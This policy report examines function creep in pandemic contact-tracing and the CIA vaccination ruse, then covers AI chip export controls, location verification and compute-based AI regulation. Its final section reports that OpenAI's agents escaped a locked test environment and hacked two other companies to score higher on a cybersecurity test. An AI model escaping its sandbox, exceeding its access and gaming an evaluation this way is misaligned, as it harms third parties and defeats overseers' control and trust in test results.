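Australia launched its own centralised app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020. It used Singapore's design but had much stronger legal protection. The health minister issued a binding order the day before the launch, and three weeks later Parliament replaced it with the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020*. The Act made it a crime to use the data for other purposes, to decrypt it without permission or to require anyone to use the app. It also overrode any other law that would have given police access to the data.

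The law seems to have worked. Australia's intelligence watchdog reported later in 2020 that spy agencies had picked up some COVIDSafe data while collecting other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. There was little temptation to do so, however, because only 779 infected people uploaded their data in the app's first year, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021).

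By the end of 2020, Australian state governments had begun asking people to scan a QR code whenever they entered a shop or café. These check-ins produced more valuable data than the COVIDSafe app, but the COVIDSafe law did not cover them. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2021) gives this as an example of the risk of writing a law for one technology instead of for an activity, such as police access to tracing data.

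Western Australia's check-in app, SafeWA, started on 25 November 2020. The state's premier, Mark McGowan, promised that only authorised contact tracers would have access to the data. Ten days later an order from the police commissioner, who was also the state's emergency coordinator, made check-ins compulsory at many venues. On 12 December someone shot and killed Nick Martin, a former motorcycle gang leader, at a racetrack. Police applied for the SafeWA data within two days and received details of 1,639 check-ins.

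Morris and Bunn (2023), in *When Trust Fails Purpose*, count seven police applications for SafeWA data by late May 2021. Three succeeded, giving the police data on more than 2,400 people. One of the seven concerned an assault that had left someone with a cut lip. All of this was lawful, and SafeWA's original privacy policy allowed disclosures required by law, although the government's announcements had told people the opposite.

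The state's Auditor General had chosen SafeWA for a routine check of government software. The health department told the auditors about the police requests in March 2021, before the public knew. That month the head of the department warned the police commissioner that the requests could damage public confidence. The government asked the police to stop, but they refused, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. McGowan said the commissioner had advised him that police could lawfully access any information unless a law expressly forbade it.

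On 15 June the government told Parliament what had happened and introduced a bill to ban police access. Parliament passed it two days later. The ban covered all data collected since check-ins became compulsory, and breaking it carried a penalty of up to three years in prison. Morris and Bunn reasonably conclude from this speed that the state could have written the protection before it launched the app.

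By September 2021, police across Australia had obtained check-in data at least six times for investigations unrelated to the pandemic, according to UNSW's *Police access to COVID check-in data is an affront to our privacy* (2021). In Victoria, police tried three times to get the data without a warrant, and the health department refused each time, InnovationAus reports. New South Wales banned police access later that year, and Victoria tightened its rules (iTnews' *NSW bans police from accessing QR code check-in data*).

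Germany had both kinds of contact-tracing system. Its official app used the Apple and Google design, but many restaurants used a private app called Luca, which recorded guests' contact details for health offices. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating the death of a man who had fallen after leaving a restaurant. They got the local health office to obtain the Luca data and contacted 21 guests as possible witnesses. German law already forbade this use of the data, and prosecutors apologised after the broadcaster SWR revealed it in January 2022. The police could not have obtained such a list from the official app, because no server stored one.

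### Phone tracking by Israel's security service

Israel assigned contact tracing for COVID-19 to its domestic intelligence agency, the Shin Bet, which had long collected location data from the country's mobile phones to find terrorists. From March 2020 the agency used phone location data to identify people who had been near someone infected, and the health ministry ordered them into quarantine. These people had not installed a tracing app or consented to the tracking.

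In this case a security tool acquired a health purpose, the reverse of the usual function creep. Because the government announced the programme openly, civil rights groups were able to challenge it in court immediately. In April 2020, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that the government could not continue the programme for long under emergency regulations and needed legislation. Parliament passed a law in July.

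Israel's High Court limited the Shin Bet's coronavirus tracking on 1 March 2021, by six votes to one. From 14 March the agency could track only the contacts of patients who refused to cooperate with human tracers, according to The Times of Israel's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance to those who won't cooperate*. Justice Isaac Amit wrote that Israel was "the only Western democracy that enlisted its clandestine spy agency" against the virus (Michigan Public (2021)). The deputy health minister called the ruling a "crime against the health of Israelis".

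Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) explains that the judges left the law in place but objected to how widely the government was using it. By then the health ministry had better tracers of its own and the vaccination campaign was going well, so the tracking was harder to justify than a year earlier. The dissenting judge, Anat Baron, wanted the tracking to stop altogether, according to the New Israel Fund's *Victory Against Unlawful State Surveillance*.

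Parliament ended the programme soon afterwards, according to *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* (Ravia and Hammer, 2021). The government revived it for a few days in late November 2021, when the Omicron variant appeared, and then let it lapse. The court's restrictions had come almost a year after the tracking began, and in that time the Shin Bet tracked people on a very large scale.

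### Red health codes for bank depositors in Henan

China's health codes, which were also used to trace contacts, appeared on each person's phone as green, yellow or red. Someone with a red code could not travel or enter most public places. Officials who could change the colour could therefore confine a person without police or a court order.

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand it back, and found that their health codes had turned red. An official inquiry counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. According to the Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone sent them. Officials had presumably matched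 a list of the banks' customers to the health code database, since being in the city could not explain the red codes of the 871 who were elsewhere.

The depositors exposed this by comparing their codes and complaining online and to journalists. Their complaints led the city's Communist Party disciplinary body to investigate, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) names Feng Xianbin, a senior official in the city's law and order committee, as the person who made the decision. Four officials and an executive of the data company that helped them were disciplined on 22 June, and Feng lost his posts.

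Two days later, a national health official said the codes were only for controlling the epidemic (Zhang, 2022). Legal experts quoted in Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov't Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022) had already called any other use illegal. But local officials could still change the codes despite the quick punishments, and Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones the next month.

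### How far the tracing tools slowed COVID-19

The evidence against COVIDSafe is the clearest. *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* (2022) followed the app for six months in Australia's most populous state. Of 619 people with confirmed infections, 137 used it. According to Information Age's *What did the 10m COVIDSafe app actually achieve*, the app flagged 205 contacts, of whom 79 met the definition of a close contact. Human tracers handled more than 25,000 close contacts in the same period. The evaluation concluded that the app did not contribute meaningfully. The Australian Department of Health had argued in its 2021 report that tracers seldom needed the app because infections were rare and existing tracing methods worked well. That is partly true, but an app that most infected people did not use would have worked poorly in a larger outbreak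 too.

Singapore's government said that TraceTogether and its other digital tools had cut the average contact tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. Faster tracing prevents infections because people isolate sooner. But the figure is the government's own, and it doesn't separate the effect of TraceTogether from that of the check-in system. SafeWA is even harder to judge, since Western Australia had very few infections to trace until 2022.

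In Israel, officials credited the Shin Bet with finding thousands of infected people. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, found in October 2020 that people the Shin Bet flagged were much less likely to be infected than those human tracers identified. Phone location data can't reliably distinguish two people in one room from two people on different floors. Many Israelis appealed against mistaken quarantine orders. China kept COVID-19 deaths very low until late 2022, but it combined health codes with lockdowns and mass testing, so nobody can separate their effects.

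The best evidence that contact-tracing apps worked comes from a decentralised one. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) estimated that the app, which used the Apple and Google system, prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases in England and Wales in the last three months of 2020. The higher figure came from comparing similar neighbouring areas with different rates of app use. People who installed the app may have been more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate its apparent effect.

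This shows that an app can be useful without giving the government a list of who met whom. It does not show that decentralised tracing works better, because England and Wales had a huge epidemic when the app arrived and Australia did not. Broader reviews are less informative. *Digital contact tracing in Aotearoa New Zealand* cites one in which 60% of studies found digital tracing effective, but a study could be counted as doing so if the technology worked or users liked it.

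### The vaccination ruse in Abbottabad

In the summer of 2010 the CIA learned that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before sending soldiers into a partner country, so it planned to obtain DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The agency wanted a way into the house, much as American agents in Iraq had used weapons inspectors to get near Saddam Hussein's security services.

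*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the plan unfolded. The CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the real purpose or informing the health authorities. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of the city, which made the campaign look genuine. A few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. A nurse reportedly got into the compound, but it is still unclear whether she obtained any DNA.

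American special forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, and the Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July. Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, said in January 2012 that Afridi had helped the operation. Pakistan later sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison. If the team never got the DNA, the United States raided the compound without the proof that was supposed to justify the ruse.

### Vaccination rates after the ruse became public

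The Pakistani Taliban had opposed vaccines for years, claiming among other things that they were a plot to sterilise Muslims. It could now cite a real vaccination campaign that had a spy behind it. In June 2012 it issued a religious edict that named Afridi and warned that polio workers could also be spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tried to measure how much this mattered. They used household surveys covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 in 115 districts, and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. Most Pakistani children who get the polio vaccine receive their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born in 2010 had therefore usually decided whether to vaccinate before the Guardian's story, while parents of children born in late 2011 decided after it.

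Comparing older and younger children is not enough, because vaccination could have changed for other reasons, such as a shortage of vaccine. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore also compared districts by their vote for a coalition of Islamist parties in 2008, expecting the Taliban's message to persuade more parents where that vote was high. In simplified form, they calculated

effect = change in districts with high Islamist support − change in districts with low Islamist support

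Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with high Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to districts with low support (the 10th percentile). For both the polio vaccine and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, the fall was about three percentage points larger for girls than for boys. This fits the sterilisation rumour, which was mostly about girls. Parents in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor.

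The study rules out several other explanations. Vaccination rates in the two kinds of district had not been diverging before the disclosure. Vaccination teams visited the more Islamist districts no less often afterwards, and the results held when the analysis controlled for local conflict. Most killings of vaccinators came later, so fear of violence can't explain much of the fall.

The study can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that followed, because parents heard about both. It also doesn't measure the fall for Pakistan as a whole, because a comparison between districts would miss any loss of trust common to parents everywhere. The surveys also left out the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where the Taliban was strongest.

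The drop in vaccination faded for children born after the middle of 2012, when health workers began bringing in religious leaders to vouch for the vaccines. By then some children had probably caught polio as a result. Polio rose more in districts with more Islamist support, by about 0.8 cases for each standard deviation of support, which roughly doubled the average number of cases in a district. That estimate uses only four years of data, so it is less certain than the fall in vaccination.

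### Attacks on polio workers and the CIA's pledge

Attackers killed about 70 health workers in a campaign that began in July 2012. Pakistani officials have counted more than 200 polio workers and police guards killed since the 1990s. The CIA's vaccination ruse can't have caused all these deaths, since militants had other reasons to attack representatives of the state. One commander who banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan in June 2012 said he would lift the ban when American drone strikes stopped. But the ruse gave the killers a partly true justification, even though the health workers they attacked had nothing to do with the CIA.

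In January 2013 the deans of 12 American schools of public health protested to President Obama about the CIA's fake vaccination campaign. They compared it to the agency's early infiltration of the Peace Corps, the US volunteer programme, a practice the government had stopped to protect the volunteers, according to KTOO (2014). The White House replied 16 months later, in a letter dated 16 May 2014 (Summers and Morrison, *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign*). The letter disclosed that the CIA's director, John Brennan, had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make "no operational use of vaccination programs" or their workers. The agency would also not seek or use DNA collected through such programmes. The order applied worldwide, to both Americans and foreigners, according to Newswise's *White House Responds to Public Health Deans*.

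No later director is publicly known to have withdrawn the order, but it is only an internal CIA policy, and a director could change it without a vote in Congress. Outsiders cannot check whether the agency obeys it, so parents in Pakistan, whom the agency deceived, have to trust that it does.

The pledge also binds only the CIA and covers only vaccination. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had run a secret social media campaign during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine. The 2013 order did not forbid this campaign, even though the campaign could put people off vaccination in much the same way as the Taliban's propaganda.

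## Enforcement of US export controls on AI chips

The United States already polices AI chips, though mainly to hold back rival countries. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries so that their governments can't use them for weapons, spying or cyberattacks. The controls apply to companies that design, make, resell or rent out chips, and collect far less information about individuals than a contact-tracing app does. Since November 2026 they have also required data centres to look into who owns their customers.

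### How the export control bureau works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company that wants to send restricted chips to China, or to a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, has to apply for a licence. BIS consults other departments, including State and Defense, before it decides. It used to refuse chip licences for China by default, but in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips.

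Licensing has also served a purpose other than security. In August 2025 the Trump administration granted Nvidia and AMD licences to sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which the controls rest, forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. It is debatable whether a share of revenue counts as a fee, but Congress did not create export controls to raise money, so the arrangement looks like function creep.

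The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns about smuggling from trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies that report their own violations, and end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there. This list comes from *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS's own agents to make arrests and carry guns. They refer criminal cases to the Justice Department, and a conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also fine a company or put it on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American technology without a trial.

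The bureau sees much less after the first buyer resells a chip. Nvidia often sells to a server manufacturer, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, and any of them could divert the chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2025 that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. These notices would help only if BIS had time to review them, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the bureau as struggling in July 2026 with a small budget and outdated technology.

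### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the compute in China.

The lower end is fairly solid, because indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. The upper end depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. If half of all smuggling is undetected, the known cases imply a total of about 600,000, and if 90% is, they imply 3 million, far above Epoch's range. Feldgoise mentions both possibilities in the interview without choosing between them.

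Even the highest figure would not prove that the controls had failed, since China might have bought many more chips if it could have ordered them openly. But the uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a new enforcement measure is working, since a rise in seizures could result from better policing or more smuggling.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and South-East Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including through purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. The study, written for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

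### Prosecutions and hidden trackers

Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Texas. By then, Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty to offences involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which they exported or tried to export using false shipping papers. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network replaced the chips' Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

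On the day of that announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. The smugglers had still broken the law in force at the time, but his decision made it harder to argue that H200s in Chinese hands were a grave danger. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* predicts that the prosecutions may lead Washington to reverse that decision.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, and two other men with diverting servers to China. The servers were part of about $2.5 billion in sales to a company in South-East Asia. Prosecutors allege that the men's associates filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers to convince auditors that the real ones were still there. If so, inspectors who count servers without testing them can easily miss a diversion.

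Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation of the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

American agents have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert, Reuters reported in August 2025. The trackers were placed in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Court papers in a California case quote a message warning the recipient to look carefully for a tracker, so at least some smugglers knew about the practice.

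Reason magazine regards the trackers as an admission that export controls don't work well. They can also be seen as ordinary detective work, since agents chose shipments they already suspected. Members of Congress now want location checks on every advanced chip exported from the country, including chips sold to customers whom nobody suspects.

### How signal timing locates a chip

The leading proposal relies on the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

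maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The message took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

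A slow reply is much less informative. After 25 milliseconds the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, a range that includes part of southern China and most of South-East Asia. It could even be next door to the landmark, because indirect cable routes, equipment and network congestion can all delay a reply. Readings from several landmarks narrow the area. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and suggests that Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips.

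IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that timing a chip's signed replies to a landmark computer is harder to fake than GPS. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that a delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which looks suspicious. Putting a relay computer beside the landmark wouldn't help, since the relay would have to wait for the distant chip to sign the reply. A smuggler could still defeat the check by copying the chip's secret key, or avoid it by keeping the chip offline.

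The check shows that a particular chip was switched on, connected and within a certain area. Repeated checks, matched with sales records, would also show which company's chips had moved and roughly where its data centres were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the method, emphasises that the checks don't reveal which model a chip is training or what data it is processing.

Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the check in either case. The article is right that a chip's location gives little evidence of its use, but it goes too far in calling tracking at scale infeasible.

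### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, which Tavenner discusses with Feldgoise. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and applied these criteria to five kinds of method:

- physical inspections of data centres
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
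- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing.

Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough against cheating, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This is strong evidence that signal timing is at least as cost-effective, provided the simulated range includes real conditions. It doesn't show that signal timing would catch most smugglers, and Feldgoise acknowledges that the method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

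The study treats location checks as a source of leads for physical inspections to follow up. This is sensible because a missing reply may only mean that a chip is broken or unplugged. CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but usually not two data centres in the same city.

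### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, and other members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Under its central requirement, the commerce secretary would have to require, within a year of the law's passage, that every covered chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

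The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose signal timing or another mechanism, such as "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, objects that smugglers could prepare for audits held at predictable times, and that the deadlines are too long. The first objection is a good one, especially if the allegations about dummy servers are true. A one-year deadline is easier to defend, because the system has to work on chips from several companies all over the world.

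The industry's main objection has been that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, the bill's co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions, so Foster is the only source for the quotation.

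Nvidia's products partly support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across sites. By late November 2026 it was planning location verification for smaller cloud companies outside the United States, though Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date. A tool a company runs for its customers may not be secure against a customer who wants to cheat.

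Nvidia also worries about trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door for tracking or remote shut-off. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that using signal timing to locate a chip requires neither, but that foreign customers who suspect American chips may not care about the distinction. Beijing has since condemned the proposed American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in opposing them, but customers in friendly countries could share its fear of remote shut-off.

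The bill's supporters have a reasonable answer to that fear. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause in the bill against kill switches and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Heritage Foundation says companies would only have to detect and report possible diversions, without handing over customer data. The Action Fund adds that chip companies already collect more revealing information, such as how much power each chip uses.

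These limits would make the Act much narrower than its critics suggest, but a later Congress could remove the clause. An intelligence agency might also want the location records to map a foreign company's data centres, much as American planners wanted to know where Saddam Hussein's guards were. Leaving the records with companies makes this harder, but an agency could still obtain them by legal order, as Western Australia's police did with a health department's check-in data.

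In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave the chip measures out, arguing that they would harm the American industry. On 3 December, while the final text was still under negotiation, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a set of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

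### The rule of November 2026

Location checks can't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Malaysia. Such rentals were legal for years. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that giving someone remote access to computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that restricts such rentals. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A data centre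 that later starts supplying such companies also needs a licence. One that was already supplying them has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would take more than a year to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than those used for the largest training runs.

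It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping and social media sites. This is meant to spare ordinary business, but the same chips can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model within a day. Neither a signal-timing check nor an ownership record would show which they were doing. An operator that relies on the exemption will have to trust its customer or learn more about what the customer is running.

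Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there if the exporter files reports. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion by private companies may also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

The same document formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes that plan as immediately controversial, and BIS never enforced it. The new rule is less sweeping as written, but it took effect on 19 November, three days after its release, and the public can comment only afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

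BIS skipped prior notice and comment under the 2018 Act (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Act exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure and from the usual court review of agency decisions. BIS had a good reason to act quickly, because companies that saw a draft could have rushed chips abroad before the rule took effect. It is less clear why BIS could not have consulted the public about the recommender exemption or the size of the threshold, since Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited".

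It is also unclear who drafted the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security advisers. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their regulations. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which could expose companies to penalties for arrangements they thought BIS had allowed. As recently as May, BIS (2026) had told bona fide data centre operators that they need not stop using their chips "until further notice".

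Private companies now do most of the monitoring and must check whether their customers are directly or indirectly Chinese-owned. The legal test is where a company has its headquarters, not anyone's ethnicity, but a cautious cloud provider might still reject customers with Chinese names as too much trouble.

### A security unit that investigated its own department

The Commerce Department has already had a security unit that treated Chinese ancestry as grounds for suspicion. The Investigations and Threat Management Service, part of the department's Office of Security, was responsible for protecting the commerce secretary and the department's staff and property. It was separate from BIS and did not enforce export controls.

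In July 2021 Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a report on the unit, based on documents and the accounts of more than two dozen whistleblowers. It concluded that the unit had become "a rogue, unaccountable police force". From the mid-2000s its agents had opened criminal and counterintelligence investigations without clear legal authority. The US Marshals Service had deputised them to protect the commerce secretary, and they used that status to act as general investigators.

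According to Wicker's report, agents searched employees' emails for phrases in Chinese, secretly entered offices at night, and disproportionately targeted staff of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent. They also investigated members of the public who had written to the secretary or criticised the census online. They left many cases open for years without finding evidence of a crime, so people could remain under suspicion with no way to clear their names.

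The people they investigated included Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American who forecast floods for the National Weather Service. In 2013 agents questioned her for hours about information on American dams that she had sought after meeting a Chinese official. The FBI arrested her in 2014, but prosecutors dropped all charges in March 2015, shortly before her trial. The department dismissed her anyway. In 2018 a judge at the board that hears federal employment appeals called her the victim of a "gross injustice" and ordered her reinstatement, but the department appealed.

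Wicker's report came from one party's staff, and the whistleblowers may have had grudges against their managers. But the department's own lawyers reviewed the unit and found that the department lacked adequate legal authority for much of its law enforcement work. A Democratic administration announced in September 2021 that it would close the unit. The next year the government agreed to pay Chen about $1.8 million.

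Congress gave BIS agents statutory powers to search and arrest, whereas the security unit's investigators stretched a narrow protective authority for about fifteen years, under administrations of both parties. The unit closed only after insiders had gone to Congress and the press.

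## Proposed controls on AI development that rely on compute

American export controls restrict who may buy or rent advanced chips, but they don't limit which models an American company may train. Several newer laws and proposals would regulate the training itself. Most use compute to decide which developers to cover, because officials can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. The table lists these measures roughly by how coercive they are.

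| Proposal | Who is watched | Who decides | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reporting laws | Large developers, mainly through their own reports | State officials and courts | Fines |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Leading developers, partly by evaluators inside the company | A government agency | The agency blocks a release or a training run |
| Chips that enforce limits | Whoever runs the chips | Whoever sets the chips' rules | The chips stop working on the task |
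| Draft superintelligence agreement | Owners of more than about 16 top chips, and AI researchers | The United States and China | Penalties, sanctions, disabled chips |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Rival countries' AI projects | Each rival alone | Sabotage, and possibly military attack |

### Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. None requires a developer to ask permission before training a model.

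New York's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the main terms. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Every developer of such a model, regardless of revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days and also protects employees who report dangers.

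New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

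These laws put little burden on companies, but officials learn little from them beyond what a company chooses to write down. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acted on a warning. The definition of an incident also has gaps. One provision covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured.

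### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's plan

An incident in July 2026 would have fallen into that gap. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might have to pace AI development.

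A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they proposed no inspectors or penalties. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that without early groundwork, governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use "much worse mechanisms".

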